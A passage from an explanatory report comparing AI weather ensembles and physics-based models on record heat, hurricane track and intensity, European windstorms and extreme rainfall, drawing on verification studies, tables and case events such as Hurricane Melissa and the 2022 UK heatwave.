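| Wind | −29% to 19% | −37% for GenCast-mini, positive for the others | 200 |

The advantage shrank with lead time. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% for heat at the old record and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind at a depth of 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 had become about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still ahead. GenCast-mini was worse than the ensemble on wind at every lead time, but it is a small model on a coarse grid, so its result is weak evidence about the full GenCast.

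ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini scored better overall than the IFS ensemble on deep heat records because they gave extreme heat a lower probability on days when it did not occur. The part of their score that came from the 28 observed cases was worse than the IFS ensemble's. When the researchers scored the full forecasts for those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the IFS ensemble. The better overall scores therefore do not show that the AI ensembles would have given a stronger warning of the worst heat.

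The 28 cases may also come from very few heatwaves. With one reading a day, a three-day heatwave over nine grid cells would produce 27 of them. Only four cases were deeper than 2.5, and none was deeper than 3.

The strongest evidence for the AI ensembles comes from cold records. At a depth of 2, all four had lower losses than the IFS ensemble on the records that happened. WeatherNext 2's average score for these cases was 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for the IFS ensemble (lower is better). There were also more cases, although these too came in clusters. This result will matter less than one for the other hazards would, because new cold records are becoming rarer.

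When checked against the HRES analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than the IFS ensemble at forecasting heat at the level of the old record. They were mostly better at levels further above it, so their advantage there does not depend entirely on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. But the researchers still took the records and the measure of local variability from ERA5, which may put the IFS ensemble at a disadvantage because its climate differs somewhat from ERA5's. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the AI ensembles' growing lead.

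### Does the IFS ensemble forecast too many heat records or too few?

The October 2026 studies seem to contradict each other. Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many deep ones. The two studies define the occurrence ratio in opposite ways, so the table gives all the figures as forecast frequency divided by observed frequency.

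| System | All heat records, 3 days ahead, HRES analysis | Heat records deeper than 2, 2 days ahead, ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 0.68 | 8.31 |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 1.39 | – |
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| GenCast, operational | about 1.05 | – |
| GenCast-mini | – | 2.52 |
| U-Cast | – | 2.22 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | – | 0.64 |

The two results still disagree after the conversion, but both can be true. A ratio of 8.31 with 28 observed cases means the IFS ensemble's probabilities added up to roughly 230 cases. ERA5 contained 5,129 heat records of any depth in the same sample, so those 230 would add less than 0.05 to the ratio for all records. An ensemble can therefore forecast too few records overall and still forecast far too many of the deepest ones, perhaps because it runs too hot in a few places.

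The studies also define records differently. Wessel and colleagues set a separate record for each hour, so an unusually warm night can break the record even if it is cooler than a normal afternoon. The IFS ensemble was much better calibrated by day than by night, and its ratio of 0.68 comes from forecasts for midnight UTC, when it is night over most land. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one record per month for both of their daily readings, so most unusually warm nights don't count.

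The choice of dataset is unlikely to explain the excess of deep records. The HRES analysis has only 21 land cases deeper than 2, even fewer than ERA5, so the IFS ensemble would still have forecast far too many when compared with that analysis.

WeatherNext 2's probabilities for record heat were almost right on average, and Wessel and colleagues found that its forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed the record were also reliable. Its ratio of 0.68 at a depth of 2 suggests that it gives too little probability to the most extreme heat. If that ratio is typical, such heat would occur about 15% of the time when the model forecasts a 10% chance. However, the ratio is based on 28 clustered cases, which are too few to justify a correction.

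### Individual heatwaves

The Lytton heatwave of June 2021 killed more than 1,400 people across the Pacific Northwest. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider et al., 2024) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, none of which had been trained on data from 2021. Across the affected region from 27 to 29 June, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models in forecasts made up to 6.5 days ahead, although the AI models did better in the ordinary summer of 2022.

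No model was much use more than a week ahead. Errors rose to as much as twice their summer 2022 size for HRES and at least three times for the AI models. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, every model's error at some point reached at least twice that of a typical ten-day HRES forecast. No model was clearly best in those cells, although FourCastNet was the worst during the peak. The researchers checked each model against its own dataset, which may partly explain why HRES did better across the region.

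AI ensembles forecast London's temperature on 19 July 2022 better than the IFS ensemble did, during the heatwave that brought the United Kingdom its first 40 °C. Wessel and colleagues found little difference between the systems' forecasts four and a half days ahead. The IFS ensemble then converged on temperatures that were too low, and even 12 hours ahead, all 50 of its forecasts were cooler than the HRES analysis. This kind of failure is dangerous because forecasters normally expect an ensemble to become more trustworthy as an event approaches. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, kept substantial probability near the correct value.

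The AI ensembles were better only in some places that day. All the systems predicted the heat in Paris, though the AI ensembles converged on the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the AI ensembles at first forecast too much heat, but their later forecasts corrected this, while the IFS ensemble forecast too little throughout.

Temperature alone can also understate the danger of a heatwave. For the humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023, the AI models that Pasche and colleagues tested did not forecast all the variables needed to assess the risk to health. With a substitute variable, the models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh. The October 2026 studies scored temperature without humidity, so their results do not show how well AI ensembles forecast humid heat.

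Hot nights make heatwaves more dangerous because people get no relief from the day's heat. In *The June 2024 middle east compound heatwave*, Nelli, Francis and colleagues examined a heatwave with extreme temperatures both day and night, and evaluated GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and the second version of FourCastNet on it. Wessel and colleagues list this study among those that found limitations in AI models. All four models are deterministic, so the study is not evidence against AI ensembles.

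Case studies can also favour AI. Pasche and colleagues found that AI models were substantially better than HRES at forecasting the winter storm that brought extreme wind chill to North America in February 2021. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues concluded that case studies give inconsistent results because the ranking of models often depends on the event. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the next heatwave, and a developer who presents only one case may have chosen it for its result.

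### Holding back extreme events for testing

Neither side has settled whether AI ensembles can extrapolate. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and Engelke suspect AI ensembles have limits similar to those of deterministic models, and are now testing them. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out such limits, but argue that AI ensembles are not currently worse than the IFS ensemble at forecasting record heat. These positions are compatible, because most records in the tests fell by small margins and translocation could account for many of the successes.

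In *More extreme weather is coming* (2026), Shruti Nath, a physicist at the University of Oxford, describes a harder test that her group has proposed. Developers would keep an agreed set of "iconic" extremes from around the world out of training and use them only for testing. Her examples are the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, however well it had been forecast.

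Nath also calls for standard evaluation protocols, because results depend heavily on the hazard, the region and the definition of an extreme. The reversals between ERA5 and the HRES analysis are a strong reason to adopt them. A standard that fixed the dataset in advance and included weather station data would stop developers from choosing the dataset that suits their model. It would also help reveal weaknesses in regions such as Africa, where Nath warns that AI models have less historical data to learn from.

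Withholding 20 events of ten days each would remove only about 1% of the 44 years of ERA5 data used to train ECMWF's AI ensemble. But developers would have to retrain their models, and removing one storm or heatwave from the data would not make it unprecedented if similar ones remained. Developers would also need to score the retrained models on ordinary days to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

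## Testing forecasts of hurricanes and windstorms

Tests on hurricanes have far fewer cases than tests on record heat, which use hundreds of thousands of readings. The Atlantic had only five hurricanes in 2025 and one in 2026. In 2025, Google DeepMind's cyclone model predicted tracks better than every physics-based model in the US National Hurricane Center's comparison. Strength is harder to predict. Most AI models greatly underestimate it, and those that predict it best were trained on records of past cyclones as well as on ERA5.

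### Why strength is harder to forecast than track

Pressure patterns thousands of kilometres across steer a hurricane. ERA5 represents these patterns well, and they appear in every day of a network's training data. But a hurricane's strength depends on its core, where the fastest winds blow in a ring that may be only a few tens of kilometres across.

ERA5's grid spacing of about 30 kilometres blurs the ring of strongest winds around a hurricane's eye. If winds average 280 km/h in a band 10 kilometres wide and 160 km/h across the other 20 kilometres of a grid cell, the average for the cell is 200 km/h. A network that reproduced the grid perfectly would therefore show a Category 5 hurricane as a Category 3.

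DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, found that early AI models produced competitive track forecasts but made large errors in storm strength throughout the forecast. When a model's starting storm is too weak, forecast centres often add the difference to its predicted strength, and some phase out this adjustment at longer lead times. DeMaria and colleagues argued for keeping it at all lead times for the AI models.

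### Rapid intensification

Forecasters define rapid intensification as an increase of at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. The U.S. National Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours and warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge. If a storm intensifies rapidly after that, people who decided to stay for a Category 1 hurricane may face a Category 4 with too little time to leave.

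Hurricane Erick struck southern Mexico at Category 3 strength in June 2025, after official forecasts had underestimated how much it would intensify. In the Atlantic, the 2025 season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, about 10% of all forecast cases. These episodes were the main reason the National Hurricane Center missed its accuracy target for two-day intensity forecasts, according to the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

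To score these forecasts, the centre uses the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The index leaves out correct all-clears, so for the town with 15 hits, 5 misses and 10 false alarms it is 15 / 30 = 0.5. For rapid intensification in 2023–2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models and predicted more of the episodes. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those seasons, so this is weak evidence that people forecast rapid intensification better than current AI does.

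### The 2025 season in numbers

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the models on identical sets of forecasts. The first table gives the average distance in kilometres between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre.

| Track error (km) | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 51 | 97 | 207 |
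| DeepMind, ensemble average | 49 | 123 | 321 | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 190 | 323 | 65 | 131 | 252 |
| NOAA, physics-based | 85 | 238 | 671 | 56 | 145 | 295 |
| NOAA physics-based ensemble average | 74 | 186 | 356 | 57 | 143 | 306 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

DeepMind's figures are for an ensemble average, which has an advantage over a single run, so it is fairer to compare them with NOAA's ensemble average. DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was still 34% smaller.

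How DeepMind's model compares with the official forecast depends on the ocean and the lead time. Its five-day forecasts were 22% better in the eastern Pacific but slightly worse in the Atlantic. The centre issues a forecast every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic cover only about 15 days of forecasting, and consecutive forecasts usually share the same errors. It would not be surprising if either difference reversed in another season.

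The second table gives the average error in maximum wind, in km/h. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's current behaviour and how past storms developed. A model has no skill if it does no better than this baseline.

| Intensity error (km/h) | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 17 | 27 | 38 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
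| DeepMind, ensemble average | 17 | 27 | 41 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
| NOAA regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 27 | 55 | 65 | 23 | 38 | 48 |
| Baseline | 25 | 57 | 69 | 22 | 36 | 45 |

DeepMind's model was about as good as the official forecast in the Atlantic but worse in the eastern Pacific. At least one of NOAA's two fine-grid, physics-based regional hurricane models also beat it there in forecasts more than two days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based global model had little or no skill in either ocean, so solving the equations of motion is not enough if the grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core.

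ECMWF's AI model had the same problem. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 the model's track errors were lower than the official forecast's, but its intensity forecasts showed essentially no skill. A service that chose the model for its track forecasts and also used its wind forecasts would have badly underestimated the danger.

Two features of the comparison limit what it can show about dangerous surprises. Forecasters could see DeepMind's output before they issued the official forecast, so the two forecasts are not independent. DeepMind's model was also unavailable for the first five storms in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison excludes Erick, the fifth, and with it one of the season's most serious failures to predict rapid intensification.

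### The 2026 season so far

No official verification of the 2026 forecasts is available yet. In preliminary figures up to 6 September, DeepMind's model led on track and roughly matched the official forecast on intensity, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A blend that corrects each model for its recent biases produced the best intensity forecasts. The figures did not include either of ECMWF's models.

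They also contain no Atlantic hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that only Isaias reached hurricane strength in the Atlantic, in October. The eastern Pacific had 10 hurricanes, 8 of them major (Category 3 or higher), so almost all the evidence on strong storms from 2026 comes from the Pacific in a year with a very strong El Niño.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii's westernmost islands in September, shows why a lower average error may not produce a better warning. Its track shifted well to the east in the last three days. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped back and forth. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center who compiled the figures, judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

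AI models gave much better warning of Isaias than physics-based models did. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes preliminary results from HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall in Florida to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The two organisations' AI ensembles did better than their physics-based ones, but not as well as DeepMind's model.

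Much of this evidence comes from people who have worked with Google. Franklin, HurriLab's founder Wallace Hogsett, and Cangialosi and Martinez from the official verification all co-wrote DeepMind's paper on its model, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). This is no reason to reject their figures, since anyone can check the positions of past storms, but it makes tests by outsiders especially valuable.

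### An independent test on 178 cyclones

Researchers at the French institute Inria and the insurer AXA compared AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on 125 cyclones from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025 (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). The cyclones came from all oceans, and each reached hurricane strength. The forecasts began 12 hours before the first recorded wind.

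An average track can mislead when an ensemble splits. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the IFS forecasts separated into several clusters, and their average could fall where few of them placed the storm. The researchers therefore turned each ensemble into a probability map and scored it by the probability density at the storm's actual position.

On this score, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data, and the operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS ensemble for 68% of 106 storms from 2021–2023. These samples are large enough to make the advantage on track convincing for these models, but it may not extend to every AI ensemble. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in a separate benchmark, *TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026), NOAA's physics-based ensemble predicted tracks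 better than the AI ensembles tested.

WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis on average. Although the AI models were fine-tuned on that analysis, their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. The analysis used here is on a 0.25-degree grid, so the shortfall against real winds would be larger.

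The AI models still produced stronger winds in storms with lower pressure. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis. The models' cyclones were too weak but otherwise plausible, which suggests that correcting their strength could work.

The test included only cyclones that formed, so it says nothing about how often the ensembles predict cyclones that never appear.

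### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of about 296 km/h, which tied the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. A week earlier, it was a weak tropical storm in light steering winds, and the models disagreed widely about its path. The table shows the official forecasts described in Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, which uses preliminary data.

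| Time before landfall | What the National Hurricane Center forecast |
|---|---|
| 5 days | A Category 4 hurricane with 232 km/h winds over western Jamaica, when Melissa's winds were only 74 km/h |
| 4 days | A major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a position error of 20 km |
| Nearly 3 days | Landfall in Jamaica as a Category 5 |

DeepMind's model had by far the best track forecasts of any individual model, and they were as good as the official ones or slightly better. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) credits the model with helping forecasters predict the rapid intensification and the landfall. But for forecasts up to four days ahead, the official intensity errors were smaller than those of every model, so forecasters added accuracy that no model provided alone.

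Even with this notice, preliminary figures put the death toll in Jamaica at 45 and the damage at $8.8 billion.

Melissa was also difficult to represent in a forecast's starting state. ECMWF's *Newsletter #186* raises the possibility that the storm was too small for ECMWF's data assimilation to handle properly, although aircraft and instruments dropped into the storm had measured it well. An AI model given such an analysis may start with a storm that is already too weak and have to strengthen it.

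Melissa is a good test near the edge of the historical record, but not outside it. Its lowest pressure, 892 hPa, tied for third-lowest in the Atlantic, behind Gilbert in 1988 and Wilma in 2005. Patricia, in the eastern Pacific in 2015, had stronger winds, at about 345 km/h. A model trained on worldwide cyclone records could therefore have learned from stronger storms, so its success with Melissa does not contradict the failure of the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones.

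Results from one storm also can't show which system is better. Even if two models were equally good, one chosen in advance would have a one in eight chance of beating the other on all three of the Atlantic's Category 5 hurricanes in 2025.

### Does training on cyclone records explain the gains?

Alet and colleagues trained DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on ERA5 and on IBTrACS, an international archive of cyclone positions, winds and pressures that experts compile after each storm. They used ERA5 alone for the first 500,000 steps. They then added the cyclone records as a second target for about 75,000 more steps and switched from ERA5 to the HRES analysis towards the end.

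Google DeepMind's cyclone model predicts a storm's maximum wind as a separate number instead of taking it from the forecast weather map, so it can forecast 290 km/h even if no cell on its 28-kilometre grid has a wind that strong. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and size were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind says it does not fully understand why the model does so well on a coarse grid.

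The clearest evidence on the value of the records comes from ECMWF, because its researchers left the AI weather model unchanged. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a small second system on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 to predict the errors in the forecast winds, then tested it on cyclones from 2025.

| ECMWF's AI model, 2025 cyclones | Before correction | After correction |
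|---|---|---|
| Average bias in maximum wind | −54 km/h | −4 km/h |
| Average error during rapid intensification | 130 km/h | 43 km/h |

The correction reduced the average error across all cases to about 20 km/h, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model. The original forecast must therefore have contained useful information about strength, even though its winds were much too low. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) supports this with its finding that AI forecasts add information about a cyclone's future strength beyond what the starting state contains.

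The problem can also be remedied without cyclone records. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model similar to ECMWF's, none of them on such records. They trained one only on ERA5 and fine-tuned the other two on ECMWF's operational analyses, one with single six-hour steps and the other with several consecutive steps (up to 72 hours).

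The version trained over several steps predicted cyclone tracks well but made the cyclones much too weak. The version fine-tuned on single steps kept most of the improvement in track, and beyond 36 hours it predicted central pressure better than ECMWF's physics-based model. Four days ahead, it forecast a central pressure of 946 hPa for Cyclone Mocha in 2023, close to the observed 944 hPa. The physics-based model forecast 959 hPa, and the version trained over several steps forecast 971 hPa. But single-step training made the general weather forecast less accurate, so a centre that serves many users may not want to adopt this version.

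These experiments suggest that using cyclone records accounts for much of the recent improvement in forecasts of storm strength, but little of the improvement in track forecasts. ECMWF's AI model already produced excellent track forecasts in 2025 without these records. The experiments also suggest that forecasters should check how a model produces its maximum wind, because two models with equally good track forecasts can differ by several hurricane categories in the strength they predict.

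It is less clear whether the corrections would work for a storm stronger than any in the archive. Part of ECMWF's correction uses decision trees, whose predictions stop changing once the inputs go beyond the training range. The other part is a neural network, which may or may not extrapolate. Maier-Gerber and colleagues report that all the systems they compared still underestimate the peak of some rapidly intensifying storms. Retraining the correction without Category 5 storms would directly test whether it extrapolates to them, and would take far less computing than retraining a global weather model.

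The correction was also developed for ECMWF's single forecast. Until ECMWF has tested it on the AI ensemble, users should treat that ensemble's hurricane winds as too low.

### Missed storms and other oceans

Common scoring rules can hide cyclones that a model fails to predict. DeepMind's comparison counted a forecast only when every model predicted an active cyclone, and it calculated an ensemble average only if at least 30% of the forecasts still contained the storm. These rules largely follow the National Hurricane Center's practice and ensure that all models are scored on the same cases. But a referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the rules favour cautious systems that miss many storms and predict the rest well, and asked for each system's hit rate.

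Referees also questioned the quality of the data outside the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. WeatherNext Cyclones learns wind speeds mainly from US agencies' estimates, which define wind speed the same way worldwide but are more reliable in some regions than others. One referee asked whether the model could wrongly apply patterns learned from the well-observed North Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. That would be a harmful form of translocation, and a test against the same uncertain records might not reveal it.

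Aircraft measurements probably account for part of the forecasts' success near the United States. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track errors were smaller when US watches and warnings were in effect, and they attribute this to extra observations. A weather service in Madagascar or Bangladesh should therefore not assume that it will get the accuracy shown in the tables above. It would need to test the forecasts on storms from its own ocean, including storms the forecasts missed.

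### European windstorms

Storm Ciarán killed 16 people in northern Europe in November 2023 and became an early test of AI models on windstorms. In 2024, Charlton-Perez and colleagues compared physics-based forecasts with those from four AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. The AI models captured the storm's large-scale structure and its position relative to the jet stream, which drove its rapid development. All four underestimated the strongest winds, and none reproduced the sharp temperature contrast near the storm's centre.

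Those four models are deterministic and now several generations old, but the problem with peak winds remains. The AI ensembles' successes on record wind came from tests on a coarse grid, and even Bris, which has a finer grid, missed the strongest winds of Storm Poly.

The remedy that worked for hurricanes can't be applied directly to European windstorms, because IBTrACS is an archive of tropical cyclones. DeepMind's main evaluation also leaves out storms once they have become extratropical. A referee pointed out that the model doesn't cover extratropical cyclones, despite its new name, WeatherNext Cyclones, and asked whether the developers planned to include them. To train a similar model for Europe, developers would first need a consistent record of the strongest winds in past windstorms. Station measurements could supply part of that record, but a storm's worst gusts often occur between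 stations.

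## Testing forecasts of extreme rain and flash floods

An AI weather model can put a storm in the right place and still miss the flash flood it causes, because a flash flood depends on how much rain falls on one small valley or town within a few hours. In tests on heavy rain, AI models often locate the rain better than physics-based models do, but they usually underestimate the heaviest rain. Flash floods account for about 85% of flood deaths and typically begin within six hours of heavy rain, according to World Meteorological Organization figures cited by Google Research.

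### Why rain is harder to forecast than heat

A heatwave can cover a million square kilometres for a week, while a cloudburst may cover 25 square kilometres for an hour. If 100 mm of rain falls on those 25 square kilometres and none falls around them, the average over a grid cell of 25 by 25 kilometres is only 4 mm, so a model that forecast the average perfectly would show light rain.

ERA5 is also poor training data for rainfall, because its rainfall values come mostly from short physics-based forecasts rather than gauges. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, point out that ERA5 is too dry over the United States and that AI models may inherit this bias. Testing the models against ERA5 would not reveal the bias. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) raises the same concern about Africa, where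 much of the rain comes from thunderstorms too small for the models' grids to resolve.

ECMWF lists local rainfall extremes caused by mountains or thunderstorms among the known weaknesses of its AI models. Its physics-based ensemble has the same weakness to a much smaller degree, because its grid is finer. The AI models have also occasionally forecast rain without cloud, because nothing in them strictly requires the two to occur together.

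### The double penalty

In this example, 60 mm of rain falls on one of nine neighbouring grid cells and none on the other eight. The table shows the scores of three forecasts, with an alert threshold of 50 mm.

| Forecast | Total squared error | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mm, but in the cell next door | 7,200 | One miss and one false alarm |
| 6.7 mm in every cell | 3,200 | One miss |
| No rain anywhere | 3,600 | One miss |

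Only the first forecast would worry a forecaster, but it scores by far the worst, worse even than a forecast of no rain, because the double penalty counts its error in both cells.

Neighbourhood scoring reduces the problem by treating the forecast values in the cells around a location as equally likely outcomes there. The first forecast then gives each place a one in nine chance of 60 mm, which describes the danger fairly. The blurred forecast still rules out anything above 6.7 mm.

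Loveday and Hertneky used this method to compare GraphCast with HRRR, NOAA's physics-based model with a 3-kilometre grid. They checked 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024, looking at six-hour rainfall at US weather stations up to 48 hours ahead. They used 63 HRRR cells to cover the same area as one GraphCast cell.

| How the researchers compared the models | All rain | Rain above the local 99th percentile |
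|---|---|---|
| At the nearest grid point | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| Over areas of similar size | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short lead times |

In the fairer comparison, GraphCast no longer had an early lead in forecasting extreme rain. HRRR did better in the first hours, possibly because it starts from radar measurements of current rain, but its lead did not last.

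The rainfall thresholds in this test are far below a 100-year storm. A six-hour total above the 99th percentile occurs about once every 25 days on average. The researchers also tested the 99.9th percentile, which rain exceeds about once every 250 days. At that threshold, HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead.

GraphCast also forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it, while HRRR forecast it about as often. Grid size explains only part of this gap, because HRRR still produced heavy rain far more often than GraphCast when Loveday and Hertneky averaged its output over areas the size of a GraphCast cell. A service that used GraphCast's raw totals with a threshold based on gauges would therefore miss many events. The researchers found that, after a simple recalibration, the models did not differ significantly over the larger areas in how well they distinguished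 extreme rain at lead times of 24 hours or more.

### The right place but too little rain

Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) describes a study by Hong and colleagues of ten of South Korea's wettest days in the summer of 2020. They compared GraphCast with WRF, a physics-based regional model, using measurements from 549 stations. GraphCast matched the pattern of rain across the country better than WRF on a similar grid, with a typical correlation of 0.54 against 0.46. But it missed 24-hour peaks of more than 100 mm on eight of the ten days.

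The forecasts underestimated rain over the Sobaek Mountains. Moist air from the southwest rises over the mountains, cools and drops more rain there than on a comparison region at a similar latitude.

| Source | Extra rain in the mountains over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Rain gauges | About 20 mm |
| WRF, 3-kilometre grid | About 18 mm |
| WRF, 27-kilometre grid | About 14 mm |
| GraphCast, roughly 25-kilometre grid | About 8 mm |

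GraphCast predicted only about 3% less moisture flowing towards Korea than WRF did, but it predicted that the air would rise less over the mountains. Its coarse grid cannot fully explain this, because WRF did better on an equally coarse one. The comparison is weakened because the researchers chose the days for being wet, and because they averaged 27 versions of WRF but ran GraphCast only once. Still, a forecaster who checked only the moisture and the position of the rain would have had no reason to distrust GraphCast.

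Other storms followed the same pattern. In July 2021, rain in China's Henan province broke the national hourly record. Messori and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GraphCast predicted the rain's location and timing better than HRES in forecasts started a few days ahead. But GraphCast underestimated the total more than HRES did, even in forecasts that began as the rain started. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) tested forecasts up to ten days ahead for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to many coasts. GraphCast and AIFS located the rain better than NOAA's physics-based models. At longer lead times, the two AI models forecast too much moderate-to-heavy rain and too little of the heaviest, while the physics-based models became much too dry.

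The Korea Meteorological Administration has run GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet in its daily work since 2024. *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models* (Shin, Choi and Park, 2026) reports that AI models tend to underestimate heavy summer rain and need correction before forecasters can use them fully.

The shortfall varies greatly between storms. *Evaluating the Performance of AI in Crisis Detection* gives preliminary results for four past disasters in which GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS underestimated peak rainfall by more than 90%. In most of these cases, NOAA's physics-based model forecast at least 65% of the peak. The four disasters were chosen in hindsight, so they cannot show what is typical. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model both captured the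 core of a storm over Queensland in February 2025, with more than 300 mm in 24 hours in places. That storm lasted for days, and more than 1,600 mm fell on one mountain range in a week. A coarse AI model can probably forecast large, persistent storms like this one, or the one that flooded Dubai, much better than an isolated cloudburst.

Some broad tests favour AI even for extremes. Biegert and colleagues found that AI models kept their advantage for 24-hour rainfall as the threshold rose. In ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS gained up to a day of lead time over the physics-based model for rainfall in general. These results are compatible with the Korean ones. Biegert's recalibrated score does not penalise peaks that are consistently too low or reflect cloudbursts that are missing from ERA5. A service can benefit from the extra notice if it corrects the rainfall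 amounts itself.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Studies of rain forecasts often report the detection rate (recall) and the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that did not come true. Both depend heavily on how much rain counts as an event.

*Physics vs. AI in Weather Prediction* (Rehman and Teferle, 2026) tested forecasts for Luxembourg and its surroundings over three periods of about 30 days. Each period included a damaging flood, one of which was the July 2021 disaster. All the forecasts started from ERA5 and ran for six hours, but WRF also used local observations. The first two columns of results count any six-hour total above 1 mm.

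| Model | Detected | False alarm ratio | Average error in the 2021 period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 77% | 58% | −1.2 mm |
| GraphCast | 61% | 54% | −1.8 mm |
| WRF | 55% | 52% | −1.6 mm |
| FuXi | 47% | 70% | −2.1 mm |

AIFS appears to perform best at the threshold of 1 mm in six hours, which is only drizzle. Its rain areas were smooth and broad, which raises both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. At the peak of the 2021 flood, only WRF reproduced the narrow band of intense rain that radar showed. GraphCast placed the rain in the right area but underestimated its intensity, and FuXi forecast almost none.

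GraphCast scored higher overall at detecting rain in 2021, a year outside its training data, than in 2016, a year inside it. Rehman and Teferle take this as a sign that the type of weather matters more than whether the model has trained on the event. That may be true for rain in general, but the comparison provides little evidence about unprecedented amounts. They also warn against applying results for a 1 mm threshold to the much higher thresholds that flash-flood warnings need.

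The ranking of models can change at higher rainfall thresholds. In a test over Bangladesh that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast had the smallest typical error for rain one to three days ahead, but for extreme rain it had a higher false alarm ratio and a lower critical success index than the physics-based models of ECMWF and NOAA.

An ensemble can represent uncertainty about where a storm will strike, but a warning rule may discard that information. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026), whose model learns from satellite observations of rain, counts a warning when at least 30% of the forecasts exceed the threshold. The researchers chose this fairly low percentage because failing to act on heavy rain is usually worse than acting needlessly. Suppose all the forecasts place the 60 mm storm from the earlier example in one of the nine cells, split evenly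 among them. Each cell then has a probability of 11%, so none gets a warning, although the chance of a hit somewhere in the area is 100%. For small storms, a service should therefore also calculate the probability for a whole district or river basin.

### Finer grids

AI models with finer grids recover some of the missing detail. *West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) compares regional models over the western United States with detailed rainfall maps from two winters. In four-day forecasts, the 6-kilometre AI model had a typical error 16.8% lower than ECMWF's 9-kilometre physics-based model and showed sharper rainfall contrasts around mountains. It still underestimated rainfall by 8.6% on average. Summer thunderstorms would be a harder test, because winter storms on that coast are large and the mountains determine where much of the rain falls.

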